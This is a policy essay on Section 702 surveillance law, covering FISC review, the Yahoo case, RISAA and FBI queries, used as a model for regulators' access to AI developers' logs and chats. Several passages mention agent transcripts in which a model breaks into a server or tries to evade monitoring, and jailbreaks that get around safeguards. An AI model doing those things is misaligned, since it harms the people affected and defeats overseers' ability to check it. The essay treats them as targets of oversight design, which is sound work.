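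Klein and Goitein read this history in opposite ways. Klein told the senators that there had not been "one documented case of intentional abuse" of Section 702, only unintentional failures that recent reforms were already reducing. Goitein sees repeated and sometimes systemic violations that the court failed to stop. Klein has good grounds for saying that no documented case shows the government deliberately targeting an American for collection. The broader claim that there has been no intentional abuse is harder to accept, because Goitein's examples include FBI agents who searched for their own relatives and colleagues. An agent might not have known that this was against the rules, but the search itself would have been deliberate.

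The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records is a good example of what can happen when judges hear only one side. The FISC approved the programme, and three ordinary federal courts later ruled it unlawful.

So "rubber stamp" seems wrong as a description of how the FISC reviews written rules, but closer to the truth about how it deals with agencies that break them. The available remedies may be part of the reason. Stopping the collection because FBI agents had run improper domestic searches would have meant losing intelligence on hundreds of thousands of foreigners. Few judges would want to do that when they could more easily ask for another report.

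### Approving access to AI logs

A log regulator could write similar rules for a court to review, covering how it chooses companies and records, removes and deletes personal material, and searches what it keeps. The main alternatives are a court order for each inspection and the EU's system of review after the fact.

| Who approves | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A court approves the regulator's procedures once a year | Rules that let officials keep chats for too long, search them for named people or pass them to the police too freely | A baseless demand to one company; officials who break good rules without reporting it |
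| A court approves each inspection | A demand with no good reason behind it, or one for far more than the regulator needs | Misuse of the records afterwards, unless the order covers it |
| The Commission decides and courts review afterwards | Demands that a developer dislikes enough to sue over | Intrusions on users, who rarely know about them; harm done before the court rules |

The EU's arrangement looks reasonable for a company's own records, because a frontier developer has good lawyers to challenge an excessive demand and trade secrets that give it a reason to. But under the EU treaties, a legal challenge doesn't suspend the Commission's decision unless the court orders it. Officials could therefore read a secret training recipe before the court rules, and a later ruling couldn't undo that disclosure. A log-access law could let the developer object to a judge before it hands anything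 over, provided it has to preserve the records in the meantime.

User conversations need stronger protection, because the developer has much less reason to contest demands for them. Suppose a regulator wants a million chats to check whether a filter blocks questions about making pathogens. The company might decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, and the users wouldn't know about the demand. A judge who had to approve it could ask why 5,000 chats wouldn't be enough. But the judge would also need to know how long officials would keep the chats and whether they could search them for something else, so a law should probably require both a court order for each large sample and approved procedures for handling it.

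Individual orders would be a poor fit for routine inspections if they required evidence of wrongdoing. Klein argues that court orders for FBI queries would block searches early in an investigation, when they are most useful. The same objection applies to a safety inspector who reads agent transcripts to find problems that nobody suspects yet. The Supreme Court reached a compromise for workplace safety inspections in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978). It held that an inspector whom the owner turns away needs a warrant, but can get one by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan. A judge could easily apply the same test to about five AI developers.

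The court would also have less reason to hear only one side. The FISC sits in secret because a foreign spy who learned about the surveillance would change accounts. Frontier developers will know they are subject to inspection, so they could attend the hearing on the regulator's procedures, and most of the hearing could be public. Users would still need someone to speak for them, preferably an advocate who can choose which issues to raise and appeal.

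The two rulings of early 2025, which treated similar wording differently for different targets, also suggest that a regulator should submit separate procedures for each kind of log. A rule that lets officials keep records for five years might be fine for test scores but indefensible for a conversation about a lump in someone's breast. If one set of procedures covered both kinds of log, the judge might approve the rule while thinking mainly of the test scores.

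None of these arrangements would catch a developer that leaves something out of the logs it hands over. Court approval restrains the government, and a judge who has read only the regulator's procedures would not know that the transcript of a break-in like the Medicare one was missing.

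## The order served on the provider

Once the court had approved a certification, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could send directives to companies without going back to a judge. A company that objected had to go to court itself or refuse to comply and wait for the government to take it to court.

### What a directive required

Section 702, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, required a company to provide "immediately" all the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection. The company had to do this secretly and with as little disruption as possible to the target's service. Besides copying emails, it might have to build a data feed or lend the government an engineer.

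A directive didn't list the targets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) quotes one in which the government promised to identify selectors "from time to time". A company could therefore receive one directive in April and new selectors, such as email addresses, every week until the following spring. AT&T's *Transparency Report* lists fewer than 500 FISA demands for content in the first half of 2025, which targeted between 15,000 and 15,999 selectors. Most of those selectors were almost certainly targeted under Section 702, since FISA's individual orders cover so few targets.

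The terms were fairly favorable to a company that complied. The government paid it "at the prevailing rate", and nobody could sue it for help it gave in accordance with the directive. It could keep its own records of the collection if it followed government-approved security procedures. These provisions did not require it to keep customers' messages longer than it otherwise would.

A company that objected could ask the FISC to modify the directive or set it aside. The presiding judge had 24 hours to assign the case, and the assigned judge had five days to dismiss it if it was frivolous. Otherwise the judge had to rule within 30 days of assignment, unless the court found good cause for an extension. The company could win only if the directive failed to meet the requirements of Section 702 or was otherwise unlawful. The directive stayed in force unless the court modified it or set it aside.

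If a company ignored a directive, the government could ask the FISC to order it to comply. The court could hold the company in contempt only for disobeying that order, and the statute set no limit on fines. Either side could appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a three-judge panel, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The parties filed everything under seal, and if the government asked, the judge had to read its evidence without showing it to the company.

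### Yahoo's challenge

In 2007, Yahoo refused directives under the Protect America Act, Section 702's short-lived predecessor. According to a chronology from ODNI (2014), the government asked the FISC to compel compliance on 21 November 2007, and the court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008.

Yahoo's lawyers had to wait four days to read the ruling and then couldn't take notes, according to their account in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014). When they received a copy on 5 May, the government wanted an answer that day on whether Yahoo would comply. Yahoo instead appealed and asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal.

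On 9 May the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and more than $440 million after eight. The court refused that day to suspend its order, and Yahoo started to comply while its appeal was pending.

Yahoo lost the appeal in August 2008. The Court of Review held that the government didn't need a warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad, and that the safeguards made this surveillance reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

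But Yahoo won one argument that mattered to later providers. In the opinion FindLaw publishes as *In re*, the judges ruled that a company could object on the basis of its customers' constitutional rights, which the government had disputed. They reasoned that having to help with surveillance burdened the company, and that Congress had let providers challenge a directive's legality without restricting the grounds. ZwillGen points out that if the government had won this argument, nobody could have challenged the surveillance until prosecutors used the results against a defendant.

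Yahoo also had to argue without seeing much of the evidence. The government gave the judges a classified appendix, longer than the file the two sides shared, which Yahoo's lawyers did not see until 2014. The appendix included an earlier FISC ruling on the procedures Yahoo was challenging. The government also assured the Court of Review that it kept no database of incidentally collected information about Americans it wasn't targeting, and Yahoo could not test this claim.

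The Intercept (2014), citing The Washington Post, reported that the government used the ruling to press other companies, including Google, AOL and Skype, to comply. The public didn't officially learn that Yahoo was the company in the case until June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. The court unsealed a final batch of documents in April 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

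### The company that won

In 2022 another company did better with a much narrower argument. It accepted that it was a provider for some services but argued that others fell outside the statute. The government has never named the company or said what those services were, and it blacked out most of the relevant passages before releasing the rulings in August 2023.

Judge Rudolph Contreras of the FISC agreed with the company that the court should look at each service separately. A firm that runs an email service is a provider when it carries email, but not necessarily for everything else it sells. The judge then considered the two parts of the definition the government relied on.

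An "electronic communication service" has to give its users the ability to send or receive communications, and the judge found that the disputed service didn't. He compared it to a mobile phone, which lets people use a communication service but isn't one itself. As a fallback, the government argued that the company fell into a category covering any "other communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or storage. The judge held that the company wasn't providing a communication service of any kind in this context and didn't have the necessary access.

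The government had argued that it needed the company's help to acquire "critical foreign intelligence". Contreras replied that if it wanted broader directives, "its recourse is with Congress". He modified the directive to exclude the disputed services and left the rest in force. The Court of Review upheld his decision in 2023, according to ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023).

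This is more evidence against the charge that the court simply approves whatever the government requests, although in this case a company with good lawyers was opposing the government. The judge gave the company's representation as one reason for not appointing an amicus.

### Congress rewrites the definition

The government took the judge's advice. In April 2024, RISAA added a new category of provider. It is listed in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* directly below the category that the government had failed to apply more broadly.

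| | Older category | Category added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "any other communication service provider" | "any other service provider" |
| What the company must have access to | Communications, while in transit or in storage | Equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications |
| Exclusions | None | Businesses that are primarily lodgings, dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments |

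The new category removed both grounds on which the government had lost. A company no longer had to provide a communication service, and access to the equipment was enough. A provider's officers, employees and agents already counted as providers themselves, and RISAA added "custodian" to that list.

Restore the Fourth, a campaign group that opposes warrantless surveillance, reads the new category as covering businesses that merely offer wi-fi to their customers. This reading of the text seems right. The exclusions protect a café, but they don't clearly protect a garage with wi-fi in its waiting room, or an office landlord whose cleaners have the key to the server cupboard. The government would rarely need to serve an order on the garage, because it could go to the customer's email company. The landlord is more worrying, because access to a tenant's equipment through the landlord might let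 the government avoid the tenant's lawyers.

The Justice Department told senators in April 2024 that it would use the new category only for the type of service in the court case. That promise didn't bind later administrations, and the public couldn't check whether the department kept it because the type of service was classified.

Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the intelligence committee, sought to put the limit into law with an amendment that would have restricted directives under the new category to services of the type in the two rulings. The government would have had to send each such directive to the FISC within seven days and report the number to Congress every quarter. But the amendment defined the type of service only by referring to the redacted rulings. A company that received a directive would have been given a summary of the definition, which would have remained secret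 from the public. Section 702 as printed in the U.S. Code contains no such limit.

### Are AI developers already providers?

Section 702 probably applied to chat services even before 2024, and the best argument for this comes from someone who was trying to protect users.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford, argued in a March 2026 lecture, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, that the Stored Communications Act covers conversations with chatbots, so police need a warrant to read them. Courts have treated data exchanged between a browser and a web server as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though no human is at the server's end. They have also treated the words people type into a search engine as the contents of such communications. Chatbot prompts and replies look much the same. Pfefferkorn concludes that an AI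 company provides an electronic communication service, a remote computing service, or both.

Federal investigators seem to agree. A Homeland Security agent who wanted records from OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act in the warrant application, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old application. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. That warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

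FISA's definitions of both kinds of service come from the same part of federal law, so if Pfefferkorn is right, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude are also providers under Section 702. That is awkward for a privacy argument, because the classification that requires police to get a warrant for an American's chats would also let the NSA collect a foreigner's chats without one.

The weaker half of the argument is that a chatbot is an "electronic communication service". Contreras quoted another court's view that this term "most naturally describes network service providers", and a chatbot user communicates only with the company's own computers. The website cases show that the traffic counts as communication, but that doesn't mean everyone who runs a website provides a communication service. However, according to ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section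 702* (2023), the Court of Review accepted that new technology would bring in new kinds of provider.

"Remote computing service" is a better fit. The term means offering the public computer storage or processing over a communications system, which fairly describes a chatbot that answers questions and saves the conversation. A version sold only to selected businesses might not be offered "to the public", but Contreras gave almost exactly this example of a service that would probably fall into the "other communication service provider" category instead. The 2024 category would cover most of the remaining cases, because a developer plainly has access to equipment that stores messages.

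No published ruling settles whether a chatbot is either an electronic communication service or a remote computing service under the Stored Communications Act, or whether the FISC would treat it the same way under FISA. The scope of the provider category that Congress added to FISA in 2024 is also untested in public.

Even on the broadest reading, Section 702 would cover foreigners' chats but not the records of a training run or a hacking test, because those have no foreign target. Under the service-by-service approach, running a public chatbot also wouldn't make a developer a provider for its internal agents.

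### How often governments ask for chats

AI companies publish counts of the requests they receive from governments. OpenAI's latest figures, in *Trust & transparency*, cover the first half of 2026. The newest request report that Anthropic (2026) listed in July covers the second half of 2025. "Content" means prompts, files and replies, while "non-content" means details such as a user's name, email address and payment records.

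| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in eighteen months, from a low starting point in its report for late 2024. They are still rare for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, covering 84 accounts.

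These counts leave out national security requests, which the companies may report only in bands. The U.S. Code lets a company under a secrecy order choose among four formats. It can use bands of 1,000 or 500 if it separates the types of request, or narrower bands of 250 or 100 if it combines them.

The formats also have different delays. A report in bands of 100 covers a full year and appears at least a year after that period ends. In the two most detailed formats, a company must wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order or directive for a new product. The purpose is presumably to stop foreign targets from working out which services the government is watching and switching to others.

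OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security requests for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 of each for all of 2024. Either company might have received none, but OpenAI's upper limit means that national security agencies were not collecting from thousands of its accounts in late 2025, whatever the law allowed. AT&T's figure for selectors was at least 60 times OpenAI's maximum for accounts.

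### When the company is under inspection

Yahoo was a third party to the surveillance, but under a log-access regime the developer would usually be the one inspected. The developer's incentives would differ so much from Yahoo's that the directive is a poor model for access to most of a developer's records.

A provider that is only a bystander has little to gain from fighting an order. If it complies, it gets paid and its customers can't sue. Because of the secrecy, it also can't expect much credit for resisting. Elizabeth Banker, who managed the case inside Yahoo, wrote that the company fought because it was the right thing to do, with no expectation of publicity. Yahoo deserves credit for that, but a system shouldn't count on providers to resist.

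A developer would have much better reasons to challenge an order in court than a Section 702 provider does. Agent transcripts might show that a model had broken into someone's server, or that the company had told a regulator something untrue. That could lead to a large fine, as under the EU's rules, or delay a release. The transcripts might also help people suing the company, if they could get them through civil discovery.

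More litigation would have some benefits, since judges would hear from both sides and regulators would have to justify broad demands. But delay is a danger, because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, and a developer could lose its case and still keep the records secret for as long as they mattered. Section 702's timetable for challenges is therefore worth copying. A month is enough time to argue over whether a regulator can see a set of test results, though a judge might need longer for a demand that covers millions of chats.

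The unnamed company's victory also suggests that developers would fight over definitions. If a law covered "AI service providers", a developer could argue that an internal agent isn't a service. Congress responded to the company's argument by adding a category broad enough to include a garage. A law on frontier developers' logs wouldn't need such a broad category, because it could set a threshold that only the few frontier developers meet and list the records it covers.

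Immunity would still make sense if it covered only the act of handing over records. A user shouldn't be able to sue a developer for obeying a lawful demand for chats, but the developer should remain liable for whatever its records reveal. It's harder to see why taxpayers should reimburse a frontier developer for the cost of being inspected.

A developer could protect itself by litigating, which happens in front of a judge, or by keeping fewer records, which would be much harder to notice. An email company can't delete its customers' mail without losing the customers, but few customers would know or care if a developer stopped saving its internal agents' written reasoning.

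Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with geofence warrants, which demand data on every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. Pfefferkorn recounts that these had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the US. She presents Google's change as a lesson for AI companies. It may be a good one for user conversations, but using the same technique for agent transcripts would do serious harm, because it would protect the company itself from scrutiny.

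Developers have their own reasons to keep logs, such as fixing bugs and catching attacks. Lawfare reports that Anthropic decided to keep all data sent to its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, a period it chose itself, partly to defend against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026), the company might not retain records unless an agency asks it to preserve them, which it will then do for 90 days at a time. That works for police who already have a suspect, but it is much less useful to a safety regulator who doesn't yet know that anything has happened.

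A developer required to keep logs could still be selective about what it handed over. If a regulator asked for every transcript in which an agent tried to evade monitoring, the company's staff would have to decide what counted as trying, knowing that each example made the company look worse. Under Section 702, the NSA gave an email company an address and the company supplied the messages, so its staff didn't have to make that kind of judgment.

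The regulator would do better to ask for every transcript from a week it chooses, or to draw a random sample from a complete index. It could then compare the archive with records the company keeps for other reasons. If the computing bills show 40,000 agent runs that week and the archive holds 37,000, the regulator should ask about the other 3,000.

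## Choosing whose records are taken

A Section 702 directive required a company to cooperate, but the agencies chose the people to target, one selector at a time. The targeting procedures that NSA (2023) filed with the FISC show how they chose, although the government blacked out several passages before releasing the document.

### From a lead to a tasked selector

In the earlier example of the shipping agent in Dubai, an NSA analyst starts with a lead, such as a report from another agency that includes the shipping agent's email address. Before collection can begin, the analyst has to assess the agent's location, nationality and intelligence value.

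To judge where a potential target is, the analyst can rely on the lead, on what the NSA's databases already contain about that person, or on further checks whose details are secret. The analyst considers all the evidence together, and one kind can be enough.

A target's nationality takes less work to establish. If the analyst reasonably believes that someone is abroad and has no specific information about their status, the NSA's procedures allow the analyst to presume that they are not a U.S. person. An American who had lived in Dubai for years and never mentioned being American could therefore become a target without anyone breaking the rules.

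The intelligence value has to be "particularized and fact-based". To target a shipping agent in Dubai, for example, an analyst needs a reason to think that this particular agent hears about missile parts, not just that shipping agents there sometimes do.

The analyst then fills in an entry in the tasking database ("tasking" means putting a selector under collection). The analyst must cite the sources for the agent's location, name the foreign power or territory concerned and explain in writing why the agent is likely to have information about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, had recommended that the NSA require such an explanation for every selector and set criteria for judging a target's value. The board later rated the recommendation as partly implemented.

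Before the NSA approves the request, someone has to verify that the entry contains the necessary citations. As written, this is a fairly weak check, since a citation can be present without supporting the conclusion. Justice Department lawyers later review each of the NSA's targeting decisions more closely.

Once the NSA approves the agent's address as a selector, it sends the address to the provider and starts to receive his messages. The NSA must keep checking that he is still a lawful target, and the main way to do that is to read more of his messages. Its analysts may read them for signs that he is in the United States, plans to go there or is a U.S. person, but how closely they read depends on their other priorities.

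If the agent flies to Boston, the NSA must stop collecting from all his tasked selectors "without delay" once it finds out, and report the incident to the Justice Department and ODNI within five business days. It doesn't automatically have to delete what it collected while he was there. The procedures require deletion if the NSA intentionally targeted a U.S. person, or someone it had no reasonable grounds to think was abroad, while the ordinary minimisation rules cover honest mistakes.

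### Counting targets and counting people

The NSA and FBI had about 246,073 targets in 2022, according to a PCLOB report quoted in Fortune (2023). ODNI estimates 268,590 for 2023, 291,824 for 2024 and 349,823 for 2025, so the total grew by 42% in three years. It has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it, except in 2020, when the pandemic probably reduced it.

These figures don't match the number of individuals exactly. If the government hasn't linked two addresses to the same person, it counts them as two targets. A whole group or organisation can also count as one target.

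The number of people whose messages the agencies collect must be much larger than the number of targets, because nearly every message has someone at the other end. Nobody outside the government can give a real figure for how many people each target corresponds with. If we invent a figure of just 20, the targets in 2025 would have had about 7 million correspondents, before allowing for those who wrote to more than one target. This is why PCLOB warned that the surge in targets increased the privacy risks for people whose messages the agencies collect incidentally.

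The government hasn't published a count of these people, or of the Americans among them. emptywheel's *The NSA Hides Its Domestic Collection by Refusing to Count It* describes how someone spent much of 2012 asking for an estimate of the American communications collected, and how ODNI and the NSA replied that it was impossible. An exact count would be difficult because an email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, so analysts would have to research people they otherwise have no interest in. This is a much weaker argument against an estimate from a sample, and the FISC had obtained such an estimate for part of the programme in 2011.

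### Messages that only mentioned a selector

The NSA collected internet messages in two ways. In Prism, or "downstream" collection, email companies and similar providers supplied messages to or from a selector. In "upstream" collection, the NSA took messages from the networks that carry internet traffic, including, until 2017, messages that were merely "about" a selector.

Suppose the freight broker in Houston emails a colleague in Denver the shipping agent's email address so the colleague can send an invoice there. Neither the broker nor the colleague is a target, and both are in the United States. But if the network happened to route the message through another country, upstream equipment could collect it because the agent's address appeared in the text.

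The equipment also had trouble with transmissions that bundled several messages together, as when a webmail page loads part of an inbox. If any message in the bundle contained a selector, the NSA got the whole bundle.

The FISC had approved the collection since 2008 on the understanding that it would pick up wholly domestic messages only in rare, mostly theoretical cases. In 2011 the government disclosed that this was wrong, and the NSA reviewed a random sample by hand. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion of 3 October 2011, by Judge John Bates, sets out the arithmetic:

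- The NSA had collected about 13.25 million upstream transactions in six months, and it sampled 50,440 of them.
- The sample contained 5,081 bundles. Ten of these included at least one wholly domestic message.
- Scaled up, with a margin for sampling error, this came to between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year.
- The NSA hadn't checked the single messages in the same way, but said that the domestic share should be no higher than among the bundles. On that basis, the judge calculated that there could be up to 46,000 wholly domestic single messages a year.

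Together these make the figure of up to 56,000 that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and others reported. This rough upper estimate depends heavily on ten bundles. It could be slightly too low, because the NSA couldn't determine whether another 224 bundles in the sample contained domestic messages.

Besides the wholly domestic messages, the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of messages a year that belonged to Americans or people in the United States who had little or no connection with a target. The review couldn't measure this group well because the NSA's reviewers stopped analysing a message once they found that one party was abroad. They didn't record whether the other party was American.

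Bates found that the targeting rules still complied with the statute, even for bundles, because the NSA was aiming at foreigners and its equipment brought in the other messages. But he ruled that the minimisation rules were inadequate for bundles and that the collection, as the government proposed to run it, violated the Fourth Amendment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he gave the government the usual 30 days to fix this, and it responded with stricter rules for handling the messages.

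"About" collection therefore continued for more than five years after the ruling. On 28 April 2017, after reporting improper searches of upstream data for information about Americans, the NSA announced that it was ending the practice (NSA 2017). It also promised to delete the vast majority of the upstream internet messages it already held. The NSA accepted that it would lose some messages to or from targets, because its equipment couldn't otherwise exclude every "about" message. In 2018 Congress barred it from resuming the practice without written notice to four committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*.

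### Selecting AI logs by account or by topic

For user conversations, an account identifier would work much like an email selector. The regulator would name an account, and the developer would retrieve its conversations without opening anyone else's. This would probably catch fewer bystanders than email collection does, because the other party to a chat is usually a model. It would still collect some bystanders' information that the user had typed or pasted, such as a colleague's email or a sister's medical results.

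However, a safety regulator would seldom start with a particular person. It might want to know how often a model gives useful answers about growing pathogens, or encourages someone's delusions. It would then have to select conversations by topic or behaviour, probably with a classifier, which is software that sorts them into categories. The classifier would have to examine every conversation to find the relevant ones.

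OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses old ChatGPT conversations for storage, which leaves only a little information, such as the date, searchable. To find every conversation that mentions The New York Times, it said, it would have to decompress and process billions of them.

This makes a topic classifier more like "about" collection than like an email selector. Both require searching the messages of people nobody suspects to find messages with certain content. The important difference is that a developer already holds the conversations and can run the classifier itself, so the regulator need not receive conversations the classifier doesn't flag.

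The developer's own records are easier to select, since a regulator can ask for the full record of a test or a week's agent transcripts. If the regulator uses a classifier to search them for suspicious behaviour, a false alarm will mainly waste an inspector's time.

### The ChatGPT logs in the copyright case

A copyright lawsuit has already tested how to select from a very large archive of chats. In May 2024, The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI asked for ChatGPT logs related to their content, partly to see whether the model had reproduced their articles.

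Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) issued the first big order in May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*. She directed OpenAI to preserve, until she ordered otherwise, all the output logs it would have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. A retention rule can therefore preserve chats that users thought were gone.

The two sides then argued about how many conversations to sample. The news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion and later asked the court for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, and OpenAI began to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers from those conversations.

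In October 2025 the news organisations asked for the whole sample. OpenAI proposed to search it using search terms and software that looks for strings of words from the plaintiffs' works, and to hand over only the matching conversations. For the other conversations, it would provide classifier results, which could show what people use ChatGPT for without revealing what they wrote. OpenAI says it had never agreed to hand over the whole sample, but National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the proposal as a change of position.

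Very few conversations would have matched, since the news organisations and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were specifically relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. On 7 November, Judge Ona Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She refused to reconsider in early December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

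The main reason was OpenAI's own defence. The company argues that its use of the articles is "fair use", partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the articles. That argument made the apparently irrelevant conversations evidence too. Stein also held that Wang didn't have to choose the least burdensome method. He distinguished an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, which OpenAI had relied on, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them.

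The judges relied on three safeguards: cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting how the parties can use the material through a protective order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang thought OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk with the last two safeguards in place.

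This seems too optimistic. OpenAI pointed out in its filing that its software isn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or a trading strategy. Such details can also identify someone when combined. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. A court can punish a lawyer who violates a protective order by leaking a conversation, but the lawyer will still have read it.

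The sample also grew. The plaintiffs had kept the right to ask for more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March 2026 to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. If none of these were in the first sample, the total is 108 million, close to the 120 million the plaintiffs originally wanted. Requiring a court order for each large sample would at least make a regulator justify this kind of growth.

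A safety regulator usually wouldn't have the plaintiffs' reason for reading irrelevant chats. To check a filter for questions about pathogens, it needs to know how many other conversations there were, but it doesn't need to read them all. The National Law Review notes that when one side controls the search software, the other may be unable to tell whether the results are complete. A regulator would share this problem with the plaintiffs. A classifier for useful answers about pathogens also relies on a definition of "useful", which the developer under inspection shouldn't write.

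### Most flags would be wrong

Even a good classifier would mostly flag irrelevant conversations if relevant ones were rare. Suppose a regulator is looking for a kind of conversation that makes up 1 in 100,000 of a 20-million sample, which is the low end of the estimate in the copyright case. The sample would contain 200 relevant conversations. A classifier that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 198 relevant conversations and about 20,000 irrelevant ones.

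It would find 198 of the 200. But 0.1% of the remaining 19,999,800 is about 20,000, so the regulator would receive roughly 20,200 conversations, of which only about 1% were relevant. The result depends heavily on how rare the conversations are and how often the classifier raises a false alarm:

| Relevant conversations | Others wrongly flagged | Relevant ones found | Irrelevant ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
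|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 198 | About 20,000 | About 1% |
| 6 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,188 | About 20,000 | About 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 198 | About 200 | About 50% |

The last row assumes a hundredfold reduction in false alarms, and half the flags are still wrong.

These false alarms don't rule out using classifiers. Handing over 20,200 conversations is far less intrusive than handing over the 20 million the court ordered, and one inspector could read them in about 17 working weeks at two minutes each. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends mainly on how the flagged conversations are used. If the regulator is studying the model and never learns who the users are, a wrongly flagged person loses some privacy. If the flags go to the police with names attached, about 20,000 people could wrongly come under suspicion.

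The number of false flags also grows with the number of logs searched. If the same classifier were run on 20 billion of OpenAI's logs, it would wrongly flag about 20 million, so a regulator should normally use a sample.

Checking what the classifier missed is harder. Suppose the developer says the classifier finds 99% of the relevant conversations, but it finds only half. The 100 it missed would be scattered among nearly 20 million unflagged ones. An inspector who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding a relevant one.

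A better test would be for the regulator to write several hundred realistic conversations of the relevant kind, have an independent technician mix them into the sample, and count how many the classifier returned. The developer mustn't be able to tell which conversations were planted, so the technician's access to the archive would have to be outside the developer's control. If only half came back, the regulator would have good grounds to ask a judge for a wider search.

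## Searching the records after they are held

FBI employees who query Section 702 data about an American search only part of the collection, because the FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to a full national security investigation it already has open. Those targets made up 3.67% of all targets in 2024, or about 10,700, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees ran queries in the year after RISAA.

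### How an agent runs a query

Suppose an agent in Houston is investigating the missile parts and wants to know whether the freight broker discussed them with the shipping agent in Dubai. The query has to meet three conditions:

- The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence information. Looking for tax fraud doesn't count.
- Specific facts must make the query reasonably likely to find some. The broker's name on the paperwork for a suspicious shipment would probably be enough, but a hunch wouldn't.
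- The search term must be designed to avoid irrelevant material. The broker's email address would probably pass, while "Houston freight" probably wouldn't.

The agent first sends an FBI lawyer a form explaining all this. RISAA also lets supervisors approve queries, but as of October 2025 the FBI accepted approval only from lawyers. In the database, the agent then opts in to searching Section 702 data, marks the term as relating to a U.S. person, writes out the facts that justify the query and enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval. If the broker were also a journalist or a candidate for office, the FBI's deputy director would have to approve the query. An agent can skip prior approval if the query could help prevent death or serious injury.

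Much of this is older than RISAA. Until 2019 the FBI didn't make its agents record a reason for searching for an American, although the other three agencies with raw data did. It then let agents pick a reason from a menu. The FISC doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts, so in autumn 2021 the FBI began requiring an explanation in the agent's own words. Agents still wrote it after running the query, and some found ways to read the results without writing anything. Since September 2023 they have had to write the explanation before running the query.

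Before RISAA, agents needed approval only for batches of queries and for sensitive subjects such as politicians, journalists and religious groups. RISAA extended the requirement to every query about a U.S. person. It also banned most queries made solely to find evidence of a crime.

### What agents searched for

NSD, the Justice Department division that audits these queries, found few problems in the early years. From about 2016 it found many more and blamed a lot of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules.

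In the most troubling queries, agents had no specific reason to expect to find foreign intelligence. The inspector general lists searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the Capitol breach of January 2021, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The agents had no facts pointing to any particular donor, though a few of the donors might well have had foreign contacts worth knowing about.

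The donor searches were batch jobs, in which an agent runs a long list of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper queries. NSD found tens of thousands of such queries from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021.

Other agents broke the rules by accident. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent opted out, so someone doing a routine check could query foreign intelligence without realising it.

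The FBI also ignored Congress's 2018 requirement to get a court order before opening the results of certain queries made only to find evidence of a crime. It never applied for an order, although the Justice Department reported several violations. The department told the FISC that the FBI had run no crime-only queries about U.S. persons in three months, which the court said "strains credulity".

Finally, agents mislabelled queries. NSD found more than 60,000 such errors in 2021, and in over 90% of them the agent had failed to mark a search term as being about a U.S. person. These queries could then run without the extra protections for Americans.

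### Counting the queries

The Record notes in its report on the FBI's latest figure that the official counting year runs from December to November, so "2025" means December 2024 to November 2025.

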